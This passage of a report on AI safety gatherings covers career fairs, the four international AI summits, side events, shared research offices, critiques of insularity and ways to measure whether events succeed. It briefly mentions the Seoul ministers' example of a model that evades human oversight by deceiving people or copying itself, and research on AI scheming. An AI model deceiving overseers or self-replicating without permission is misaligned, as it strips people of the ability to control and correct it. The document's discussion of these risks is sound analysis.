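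The career fair took about twice as much work as the hackathon, mainly because the organiser had to persuade employers to come before there were candidates to show them. Emails from Mox, the host venue, worked better than messages from the organiser, whom the employers didn't know. The organiser fell ill the day before the hackathon, which went ahead only because an experienced volunteer stepped in. Anyone planning a similar event should first find a deputy and a well-known partner.

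The organiser guessed that around 40% of the fair's attendees came from outside the EA movement and its conferences, including people from cybersecurity. The organiser preferred hackathons to another summit, but also thought the field lacked a very large AI safety conference outside EA Global. These views are consistent if the large conference is for meeting people and the hackathon is for finding out who can do the work.

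### General deep-tech fairs

There is little sign that general deep-tech fairs have played any part in AI safety. Despite its name, Deep Tech Connections' *Alignment Summit* in Santa Clara, California, was about matching start-ups with government priorities. Its programme had a session on AI, autonomy and cybersecurity but didn't mention AI safety. Deep Tech Week's *AI at the Deep Tech Frontier* (2026) advertised an evening for founders, executives and investors in San Francisco on 23 June 2026, with 244 people registered. It covered investment, regulation and international growth, and didn't mention safety either.

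A safety start-up with a finished product might still find customers at such a fair. Researchers who only have an idea will probably do better at AViD or an AI Security Forum, where people can judge whether it works.

However, safety organisers could copy some of the Santa Clara format. Participants spent several hours in assigned rooms of about 50 people. Each room had an industry expert who knew the buyers and budgets, and a facilitator whose job was to make sure the group finished with clear next steps. Another session explained how a first meeting with a federal agency can lead to a contract. AViD covered the technology in much more depth, but its published programme included nothing comparable on who would buy it.

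### Objections to commercial safety work

Investors may push a company towards whatever sells. If a hackathon requires every project to be suitable for venture capital, it excludes free tools and treaty inspections before anyone has considered their value. Some technologies have both commercial and safety uses, such as proof that a cloud company is running the model its customer paid for. For technologies with only safety uses, organisers should invite donors and public funders and let teams propose a non-profit, so that researchers don't have to invent a large market for something that only a few governments need.

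Critics also worry that safety products speed up AI development. Joshua Saxe of Meta gave a talk in Las Vegas on how to deploy AI agents securely so that they can make sensitive decisions. Such work may prevent accidents, but it also removes a reason for companies to hold back. Ammann answers part of this objection by arguing that verification could allow wide access to AI without giving up security. Verification might even help companies slow down. OpenAI has said that a coordinated slowdown could be useful at critical moments, and competitors would need evidence that everyone was taking part.

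The Berkeley participants disagreed about how much political leaders would change their decisions if verification improved. Funders therefore shouldn't assume that building the technology will lead to an agreement. They can ask whether a product would still be useful if companies slowed down. An inspection device would be, but a tool that mainly speeds up deployment probably would not.

Companies can also use "safety" as a sales label. Proof that a company is running the model an auditor tested is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model is safe or that the audit was done well. Event organisers can have interests too. The Center for AI Safety co-hosted AViD, and its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, campaigns for the Chip Security Act, which would increase demand for some of the technology that AViD covered. It isn't improper for a host to support a law for technology it believes in,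 but it should tell participants that it does.

Lucid's agreement with its testers is a good model for dealing with exaggerated claims, because the company doesn't control the attacks and can't hide a failure. Organisers could ask anyone demonstrating a security product to say which attacks it is meant to stop, who has tested it and whether the results are public. They could still let a start-up without independent tests take part, and introduce it to people willing to try to break its product.

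## Government summits and the events arranged around them

A device for inspecting data centres is of little use until governments agree on what it should check. Since 2023, leaders and ministers have discussed AI at four international summits. Safety organisations can't set a summit's agenda, but they hold their own events nearby because many of the people they want to reach are in the same city for a few days.

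### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government kept the first summit small. About 150 people attended on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The list of confirmed guests in the government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 foreign governments, 46 universities and civil society organisations, 40 companies and related groups, and seven international bodies. It includes the safety groups Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, the funder Open Philanthropy, and the chip designers Nvidia, Arm and Graphcore. The AViD workshop had no speakers from chip designers.

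On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They promised to study these risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration doesn't require any country to adopt a particular rule.

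On the second day, a smaller group made up of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release. China was not part of this group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would arrange tests of models developed in their own countries and share the results where they could do so safely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

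Participants also discussed stricter measures and agreed to return to them at later summits. Some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, at least for models above a certain level of capability. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law.

Governments kept several of the promises they made at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio led the scientific review they had asked for, which became the International AI Safety Report, with an interim version ready for the next summit. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Companies were slower to keep their promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access to their models that they had promised.

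### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was meant to be a small online meeting between two larger ones. South Korea and Britain co-hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024, and most of the sessions were virtual, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan signed the Seoul Declaration. They also said they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety, which would build on the safety institutes several of them were setting up. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this statement.

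The ministers' statement is the most specific that the summits have produced on severe risks. Its two examples are a model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons and a model that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds above which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

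Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers were to publish safety frameworks, explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, before the Paris summit if they had not already done so. But each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, so it can meet the deadline and keep its promise with a framework that would rarely stop it from developing or deploying a system.

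Both promises led to further meetings. The new network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Immediately afterwards, the UK government arranged a conference where developers could compare how they were carrying out the Seoul commitments. The conference is one of the few clear cases of a summit promise leading to a working meeting for the people who had to keep it. The date was also a good choice, because the companies still had more than two months before the Paris summit.

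MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai signed up later, just before the Paris summit. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the original sixteen.

### Paris and New Delhi

More than 90 countries attended the French government's AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and emphasises digital divides, open models and the United Nations' development goals. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities, next to human rights and ethics. The statement does not contain the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to prepare after the Seoul summit.

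Business Standard counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61 countries and the same two organisations, perhaps because some countries signed late. Neither the United States nor Britain signed, although Britain had started the summit series.

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was far larger. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet attended, as did the leaders of seven countries. One participant said Chinese attendance was "almost nonexistent" because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year.

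The United States and Britain signed the declaration this time, and so did China. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports 88 adopters when the summit closed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and international organisations. One of the declaration's seven "pillars" is about secure and trusted systems, and the others include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI. All of its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes.

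Investment received much of the attention at India's AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gives a total of $200 billion, while Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* reports over $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for deep tech. The deep-tech money could matter to the hardware and security start-ups that safety researchers want to work with, but only if some of it goes to products such as verification tools. Pledges are easy to announce, and some of the investment might have happened without the summit.

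Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

| Summit | Participants | Main texts | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | About 150 people | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Testing plan backed by ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders, ministers and companies, mostly online | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
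| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | More than 90 countries | Statement by about 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Several more companies had joined the Seoul commitments days earlier |
| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | More than 100 countries and hundreds of thousands of people | Declaration by 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges |

### Whether the summits lost their purpose

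People who wanted the summits to prevent catastrophes have good reason to be disappointed. At Bletchley, governments postponed the stricter measures to later meetings. In Seoul, they made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety, but they also started work on thresholds for severe risks. The main text from the Paris summit no longer included that work. None of the four summits produced a rule that a company could be punished for breaking.

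The change also has defenders, who argue that an agreement on AI will eventually need the countries that host data centres, supply chips and energy, or buy AI services. Many of these countries had no part in the first summit. Their governments often want help with skills and infrastructure first, as the United Nations consultations showed, and have little reason to attend a summit that offers only warnings about models built abroad. The American government, which had refused to sign in Paris, also returned in New Delhi.

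The number of signatories is weak evidence for this second view, because governments sign vague texts more readily. Ten countries and the EU backed the testing plan and the Seoul Declaration, while the much more general New Delhi Declaration had about eight times as many supporters. The wider membership also did not add the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier models, because both had already signed at Bletchley.

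The larger summits would be easier to defend if the small group had continued its work alongside them, as it did in Seoul. A host can hold a festival for investors and a meeting about model testing at the same summit. When the only common text is one that nearly 90 governments can accept, the countries with safety institutes have to make progress elsewhere. An organiser who cares mainly about catastrophic risk should therefore follow the smaller meetings between summits, such as the one in San Francisco, at least as closely as the summits.

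### The complaint about who was left out of Bletchley

Two days before the first summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. In Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote dangers. They said the government had marginalised the people already affected by AI, such as workers fired by an algorithm or borrowers unfairly profiled by one. The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose members represent 191 million workers.

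Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said attendance was limited because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He expected the places to be split roughly equally among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The government also consulted people who could not attend. Its summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events, held with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, that reached hundreds of people and organisations.

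In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but he wanted the summit to address them because the consequences would be so serious, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports. Summit participants also discussed bias, elections and inequality, and many wanted governments to deal with present and future harms at the same time.

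The guest list only partly supports the critics. It included slightly more organisations from universities and civil society than from industry, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on it. But it included no trade unions. The size of the venue explains why most organisations had to be left out, but not why the government gave none of the 150 seats to a union confederation. Companies also had more influence on the second day, when the testing statement named only governments and companies as taking part.

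Being consulted was a poor substitute for attending the summit, because the government asked for views only after it had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September. The people it consulted could comment on the agenda but had little chance to change it. According to the government's summary, the consultation events also did not try to find out whether participants shared a position.

One suggestion from the consultation did match a result of the summit. Participants wanted a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks, and days later the governments commissioned Bengio's report. Ministers may have wanted such a report anyway, but the case shows that a request has a chance at this stage when it is specific and cheap and doesn't require any government to give something up.

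Smaller countries had a similar complaint. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only countries from sub-Saharan Africa to sign at Bletchley, and none of them belonged to the group that agreed on testing. Britain responded partly with funding, announcing an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI development in Africa. That money may be useful, but it gives African governments no say in how other countries test models that Africans will use.

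The later summits admitted many more countries and people. A civil society group at Bletchley shared a building with perhaps 150 others, including the ministers. The New Delhi summit was much easier to get into, but it was probably much harder to speak to anyone with power there. The summit also set a world record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, though signing the pledge gave them no opportunity to say what the policy should be.

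### What organisers have held alongside the summits

The best-documented side event is the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and elsewhere in Britain from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Its organisers wanted to include people and subjects that the summit left out. They had 24 partners from industry, universities and civil society, including Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Ten partners were also on the Bletchley guest list, so Fringe speakers had some chance of reaching the summit through them.

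Attendance figures exist for one part of the programme, an evening on AI and research. Digital Science's *FuturePub London* reports that people took all 250 tickets and about 180 came. Organisers of similar evenings can expect more than a quarter of ticket holders to stay away, especially in a week with many competing events.

The Fringe included a People's Panel on AI, for which organisers chose 11 members of the public from across the country, most of whom knew little about AI. Over four days the members attended sessions at the British Library, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and discussed what they had learned with the help of professional facilitators. They then made seven recommendations. One was for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments. Another was for something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could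 open after an AI system went wrong.

Eleven people can't represent a country, and the panel's members did not agree on everything. But the flight recorder proposal is as practical as many from specialists, which counters the common objection that the subject is too technical for the public. A summit host could also afford to copy the format, and the organisers recommended that every future summit include something similar.

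It is harder to show that the Fringe changed any policy. Its final report welcomed the mention of bias, privacy and skills in the British government's later plans for regulation. Officials had been working on all three long before the Fringe, so the mention is weak evidence of influence.

Some critics held their own event, the AI and Society Forum, in London on 31 October, the day before the summit. The groups behind the open letter spoke there. They had released the letter the day before the forum, which made sense because journalists were already writing about Bletchley and needed someone to disagree with the government.

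The summit itself is a bad time to try to change its text. Governments could agree to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day only because officials had negotiated it beforehand. An organiser who wants a particular sentence in a declaration has to reach those officials months earlier, through private meetings or a consultation. The scientists who held the first International Dialogue near Oxford in October 2023 met early enough to brief people before the summit, but after the UK government had set the summit's objectives.

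Seoul offered few opportunities for side events because so much of it took place online. In Paris, organisers had to compete with each other. IASEAI and the AI Security Forum both met in the four days before the summit, which was convenient for people already travelling to it, though IASEAI attracted few officials. These events probably had little effect on the summit itself, since the Paris statement gave very little space to the risks their speakers described, so their value depends on what attendees did afterwards.

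In 2026 IASEAI stayed in Paris and met four days after the New Delhi summit ended. It could no longer benefit from people travelling to the summit, but it still drew a large audience. An event that can draw its own audience may be better off in a quieter week.

An organiser can also use a summit without attending it. After the New Delhi summit, the AI Fringe and the trade association techUK held a discussion in London where people from government, companies, universities and civil society described what had happened at the summit. Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* advertised it as a panel followed by drinks. An event like this costs a small organisation far less than flights to India, and returning officials may have more time to talk than they did at the summit.

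Summits may be most useful to outsiders as deadlines. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before Bletchley. The Paris summit was the deadline for the Seoul commitments, and Nvidia and others signed up three days before it began. Some of these companies might have acted anyway, but executives and ministers want something to announce at a summit. A safety organisation can prepare for this by proposing one specific step that a company or government could complete in time, such as publishing a test result or giving an institute access to a model. The organisation should make the proposal several months ahead and hold a meeting after the summit to ask what became of it.

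### Bringing engineers to legislators without a summit

At FAR.AI's Technical Innovations for AI Policy conferences in Washington, engineers and researchers explain to US lawmakers and their advisers what is technically possible. The first took place in spring 2025 and the second in March 2026. The conferences are smaller than a government summit and have no summit deadline to meet.

This arrangement has advantages over a side event. FAR.AI chooses the subject, so verification or chip security can fill a whole session instead of sharing the agenda with energy and investment. The officials work nearby and don't have to leave a summit to attend. Members of Congress can also put a requirement into a bill and name the agency that will enforce it, whereas summit declarations are voluntary.

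Participants at the 2025 conference, for example, discussed Representative Bill Foster's proposal for location checks on AI chips. The proposal is far more precise than anything in the four summit declarations. The bill already existed, but the conference gave engineers a chance to examine it. A legislator needs to know whether a chip's location can be verified, and an engineer may discover that a small change in the wording would make a requirement much cheaper to meet.

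A conference in Washington can't replace an international meeting. American law reaches a large share of the important AI companies, but Chinese developers are mostly outside it, and foreign governments may distrust rules they had no part in writing. An ordinary conference also puts little pressure on companies to announce anything by a certain date. Organisers who want a law should spend their money on reaching legislators and their staff in one capital, and return often enough to answer questions as a bill changes. A summit is better for a request that several governments have to accept together, as long as the organisers have found at least one government willing to put it on the agenda.

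## Offices, seminars and contacts between events

Most gatherings last three days or less, but the study of American grant reviewers suggested that repeated contact matters. In AI safety, people can keep meeting in shared offices, at a conference venue in Berkeley, at weekly seminars and in local groups. The people who run these places also have some say over who gets into the field.

### Shared offices

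In a shared office, people from different organisations work in the same building and usually eat together. Constellation in Berkeley seems to be the largest one for AI safety. Its published figures range from over 100 to over 200 people a week. Its call for visiting fellows says that, unlike a conference, it "operates continuously". FAR.AI runs a smaller office in Berkeley, FAR.Labs. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) houses small research organisations and several training programmes. BlueDot Impact's *State of AI Safety 2026* describes Collider as New York's first workspace for AI safety and other "impact" work.

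| Office | Opened | Who may work there | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | By June 2023 | Selected organisations and individuals, fellows, short-term visitors | Largely Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), with at least $22.95 million, some of it for programmes |
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | March 2023 | Organisations and individuals who apply, visitors | Members, who pay roughly what their places cost |
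| LISA, London | September 2023 | Selected organisations, training programmes and individuals | Largely Open Philanthropy, with about £2.5 million |
| Collider, New York | By 2026 | Researchers, fellows and visitors | Not stated |

The grants to Constellation began with $3 million in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. At the time, about 20 organisations were using the office, which was a project of Redwood Research, the non-profit that co-organises ControlConf. The largest grant, $16.75 million in June 2024, also paid for research, workshops and fellowships (Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*). LISA received three grants, the latest known being £1.268 million in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*).

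FAR.Labs comes closest to covering its own costs. About six months after it opened, it had roughly 30 members, mostly from four organisations, and ran at cost or at a slight loss, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. A later job advert, *Co-working Space Manager*, gives a figure of over 40 people. But members who live on grants probably pay their fees from them, so the same donors may be supporting the office indirectly.

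None of these offices is open to everyone. Constellation offers continuing access to established people and organisations "in our network" whose work fits its mission (Constellation's *Programs*). Newcomers can apply for fellowships, and experienced professionals from other industries can come for short visits. Visiting fellows get housing, travel and meals but no stipend, and Constellation expects them in the office about three days a week (*Visiting Fellowship*). These terms suit someone with a salary or savings better than someone who has just left a job, although Constellation says it may help applicants who need money.

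People who mainly work elsewhere can become visiting members of LISA and use the office occasionally. Organisations can reserve desks or private rooms and run events there. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership "in its complete discretion", according to its *Membership overview*. An office needs a way to remove people who behave badly, but researchers who depend on the desk and the contacts may hesitate to criticise the people who control their membership. Written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that problem with little added burden.

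FAR.Labs has the easiest terms for an outsider. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, it hosts visitors for free for up to four weeks. An organiser could encourage two people who met at a workshop to spend a week there testing whether their project works.

### Lighthaven and the cost of a building

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that organisers can rent for conferences and residential programmes. Its owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) reports that the campus cost about $3.6 million in 2025 and earned about $3.2 million, mostly from clients, with donations covering the difference. Without the $1 million it paid in mortgage interest, the campus would have made a surplus of about $600,000, so its income covers its operations but only part of the cost of the property.

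Renting to outside clients makes a venue less dependent on donors, but it also affects who uses the building. One critic objects that Lightcone Infrastructure provides a platform and services to people who are building dangerous AI. A venue that turned away every such client would need more donations, but Lightcone says that many institutional funders have stopped or reduced their support for political or institutional reasons. It expected to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Organisers who rely on one specialised venue would be safer with a second one in mind.

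### Seminars, local groups and directories

A seminar is much cheaper than an office and gives people a regular reason to meet. According to *Events*, FAR.AI holds one every week at FAR.Labs and streams it. People elsewhere can hear the talk but miss the conversation afterwards. LISA's calendar has included a technical talk on automating AI control research and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

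The event on LISA's calendar most relevant to conference organisers is "Reflect & Connect", a session for people who had just been to EA Global. It had a waiting list. A session like this gives attendees a deadline for following up on their meetings, and it needs only a room and a host. Organisers of other conferences could hold one in each city that sent more than a few people, ideally within a month of the conference.

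Collider holds evening events every week, according to its *Community Associate*, a job advert from June 2026. Some of its events are open to people outside the field. Collider's *The Law and the Future of AI* invited anyone curious about what lawyers could contribute, and *SPAR x Collider NYC Coworking Day*, a half-day of shared working with the training programme SPAR, welcomed people who were "just exploring the field". Registration for both required the host's approval. The State of AI Safety evening began with half an hour for conversation, followed by 45 minutes of short talks and half an hour of questions. One speaker, an aide to the state legislator Alex Bores, had worked on the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

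Local groups can reach people who would never travel to a conference. One in Christchurch, New Zealand, claimed more than 500 members in its first nine months, and its founder also organised a national AI safety conference for 80 people. These figures come from a funding appeal, Manifund's *1 year lease launch New Zealand's first AI Safety co-working space/events hub*, and people can join an online group without attending anything. Local groups don't always need their own premises. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford AI Safety Initiative £14,500 for access to a shared office, about 1% of the size of its 2025 grant to LISA. The Oxford grant is listed alongside Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support*.

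People find these groups through online directories. Volunteers and others who organise AI safety communities maintain one that lists events, training programmes, local and online groups, courses, jobs and funders, and they update most of these lists every few days. It also lists advisers who offer free calls. Organisers should submit their events to such a directory, because otherwise the news mostly spreads among people who already know each other. Attendees also need the directory after an event, when they return to a city where they may know nobody in the field.

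### From a conference to a job

Supporters of these places hope that a newcomer will meet someone at a conference, join a training programme, work in a shared office and then find a job or a grant. No published account seems to follow one person through all these stages, but there is evidence for each stage.

The attendee who became a research fellow after the 2024 Bay Area conference went through the first two stages. The later stages are best documented in London. Leap Labs, a small research company, hired its first full-time researcher from among the graduates of ARENA, a technical training course. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, says in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, from about the end of 2023, that she first met the new employee in the office. ARENA was then about to run its next course at LISA, in January and February 2024, and had received nearly 400 applications. A participant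 in the MATS training programme also took a job with one of LISA's member organisations.

Alex Mallen was a visiting fellow at Constellation in Berkeley before he joined Redwood Research. He thinks without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley long-term or got the job, "at least not within the year following". This suggests the fellowship may have sped up his career rather than changed its direction, which is still valuable if time is short.

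All of these are success stories that the offices or event organisers chose to publish. According to Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, four of the five people who wrote LISA's testimonials were on its advisory board, which LISA relied on when it chose new members. Their accounts are specific and probably true, but the writers helped to found the office, and the testimonials don't cover trainees who used it and found no job.

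Some newcomers may instead seek a research grant from FAR.AI, which has a $12 million fund provided by Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to judge open applications. The grants listed in *Programs* went to researchers at universities in California, Maryland and Zurich, so the experts did look beyond the offices. But a good researcher whom none of the experts has met can't apply, though FAR.AI says it plans to invite public proposals.

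### The criticism of insularity

People who share offices, and sometimes homes, are prone to groupthink and may have to judge the work of their friends. Open Philanthropy noted in its record of the 2023 Constellation grant that some of its staff worked in the office it was paying for. A grantmaker there could easily have lunch with someone whose application she is about to assess.

Celia Ford makes this criticism at length in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. One of her examples is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its founder and several researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By then he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation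 and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Ford doesn't accuse any of them of acting improperly, and her sources generally thought people handled such tensions in good faith.

She also describes how the research may suffer. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers saw what they hoped to see, and the critics fear that a small, overlapping set of authors could make the same mistake about AI. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want better experiments.

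Ford relied on interviews, published papers and grant figures. These are good evidence that the ties exist, since many of the ties are public, but much weaker evidence that they have made the research worse. Neither she nor her sources compared work from inside the community with similar work from outside. The complaint about reinvented methods is the easiest to check, since a reviewer can look for the earlier papers.

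Ahmed and co-authors reach a related conclusion in a *First Monday* special issue on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) introduces in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. They argue that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members bring its ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations where they work. Ahmed and co-authors also warn that moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate in this community, and that outsiders need to understand its culture before they can judge the claims.

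The paper's evidence comes from web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. It does not cover offices or conferences, so it supports the claim about shared ideas better than the one about shared buildings. Ahmed and her co-authors also wrote soon after the FTX money ended, when the field was smaller. How a belief spreads doesn't settle whether it is true, but it affects how much weight to give to the number of people who hold it. If twenty researchers learned about AI risk from the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently.

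### Replies to the criticism

Defenders say close contact speeds up the work. Marius Hobbhahn says several research collaborations at Apollo Research came from conversations over lunch and dinner at LISA. Rumbelow says LISA's members can personally refer each other to people in government and at other research groups. Checking a stranger's competence takes time, as Altair found when hiring, and a small organisation may have nobody to spare for it. These are good reasons to share an office with collaborators but poor reasons to share one with a funder, whose job includes finding people nobody in the building knows.

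Some of Transformer's readers replied that the criticism was out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now advertises on LinkedIn to attract people from outside effective altruism. Another said that most MATS participants publish at a main conference and that the UK AI Security Institute had worked hard to involve academics. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, which suggests that the field now draws on far more people. But the same few experts may still choose among the applicants. A reader who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that researchers spend too little time checking their assumptions.

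Other sciences are close-knit too. Academics marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs at the same university has a name, the "two-body problem". Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that mainstream AI research is also intellectually narrow. They used interviews and computational analyses to trace how the field came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They think this concentration has held back work on explainability and ethical harms, so the problem is common but can still be damaging.

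AI safety differs from most sciences mainly in its funding. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of it that a researcher who falls out with its staff has few other places to apply. Friendships between researchers matter less when there are several funders in separate offices. New donors may therefore reduce conflicts of interest more than any rule about offices, provided they don't take their recommendations from the same people.

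### What an organiser can do

Before deciding on proposals for talks and grants, an organiser can have them reviewed by outsiders, meaning people with no desk in one of the shared offices and no grant from the event's main funder. A language-processing researcher could tell the organisers of an interpretability workshop which of its ideas are already old, and an information security specialist could do the same for a workshop on AI control. The organiser should pay these reviewers, since the work is for someone else's field.

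Offices can also host critics. Giving a sceptical academic or an AI ethics researcher a free desk for a month would cost little and allow more time for argument than a 20-minute talk. Seminar organisers could reserve one session a month for someone who disagrees with the previous speaker.

Disclosure should extend to personal ties. Members of a selection committee can tell the chair if they share an office, a home or a close relationship with an applicant, and then let others decide on that application. The chair doesn't need to publish the details. An office should publish its funders, its member organisations and the names of the people who decide on admission. Some of this is already public, but few newcomers would think to look in a charity register. For example, the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, among LISA's trustees.

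New offices can spread the field beyond its usual places, although some open close by. Mox opened in San Francisco in 2025 because its founder wondered why all the AI safety hubs were across the bay in Berkeley. Austin recalls in *Fundraising for Mox* that the people who ran those hubs agreed the city needed one and hoped somebody else would do it. Toronto is much farther away. Trajectory Labs has run an office there for about 30 people since January 2025, with more than one event a week. A new city brings in new colleagues but not necessarily a new donor, since Open Philanthropy funds the Toronto office too.

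Anyone planning such an office can test demand before signing a long lease. The organisers of a proposed Boston hub first asked people to register their interest (*Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub*), and NYC Impact Hub planned a six-to-nine-month pilot, shared with people working on animal welfare and other causes.

Events are easier to move than offices. Besides its workshops in Seoul and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, FAR.AI held a meeting on AI-enabled terrorism in New York on 22 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. A distant location does little good if the usual guests fly in. An organiser could let a local university or group choose half of the participants and give it some money to run a monthly seminar afterwards.

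## How to tell whether a gathering worked

Organisers can ask how much people liked an event, whom they met, which of those people proved useful, whether anyone changed jobs or started a project, and what research or policy followed. Each answer is closer than the last to what funders care about, but takes longer to arrive and is harder to trace back to the event. Most published evaluations rely on the earlier questions in this list.

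| Measure | How organisers collect it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A survey at the end of the event | Scores are nearly always high, and people who stayed away don't answer |
| Connections | Attendees count the people they would now ask for a favour | People disagree about what a favour is, and contacts fade |
| Useful connections | Attendees count the people who might help their work | Each attendee sets their own standard, and much of the answer is a prediction |
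| Changes of job or project | A survey or interview some months later | Few people reply, and some would have made the change anyway |
| Research or policy | Publications, grants, laws and interviews | Results take years and have many causes |

### Satisfaction and connections

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asks attendees how likely they would be to recommend EA Global. London set the record in 2025 with 9.07 out of 10, and CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* gives an average satisfaction rating of 8.6 since 2018. A regional conference in New York got 8.94, although about as many people complained that its talks were too general as that they were too specialised. Scores this close together are little help in judging which conference did more good.

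Organisers may also misread why a score is high. SEADS analysed EA Global surveys from 2016 to 2020 for CEA and found that people who rated community-related activities more highly were more likely to recommend the event. SEADS warns that this doesn't show the activities caused the recommendations. People who enjoyed the event may rate everything highly.

CEA also asks attendees to compare the conference with the best alternative use of their time, and they rate it five to six times as valuable. This is a better question because it makes people think about what they gave up, but they still have to guess the value of a conference that has only just happened.

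Attendees have reported over 155,000 connections since 2018, or eight to nine each. A connection is someone they would ask for a favour, but a favour can be anything from a short email to weeks of help. One person who had been to about five EA conferences said that after six months they would ask almost nobody they had met there for a favour. They still considered nearly everyone from a retreat ten years earlier a friend. Counting connections makes events where people have many short, pleasant conversations look more successful.

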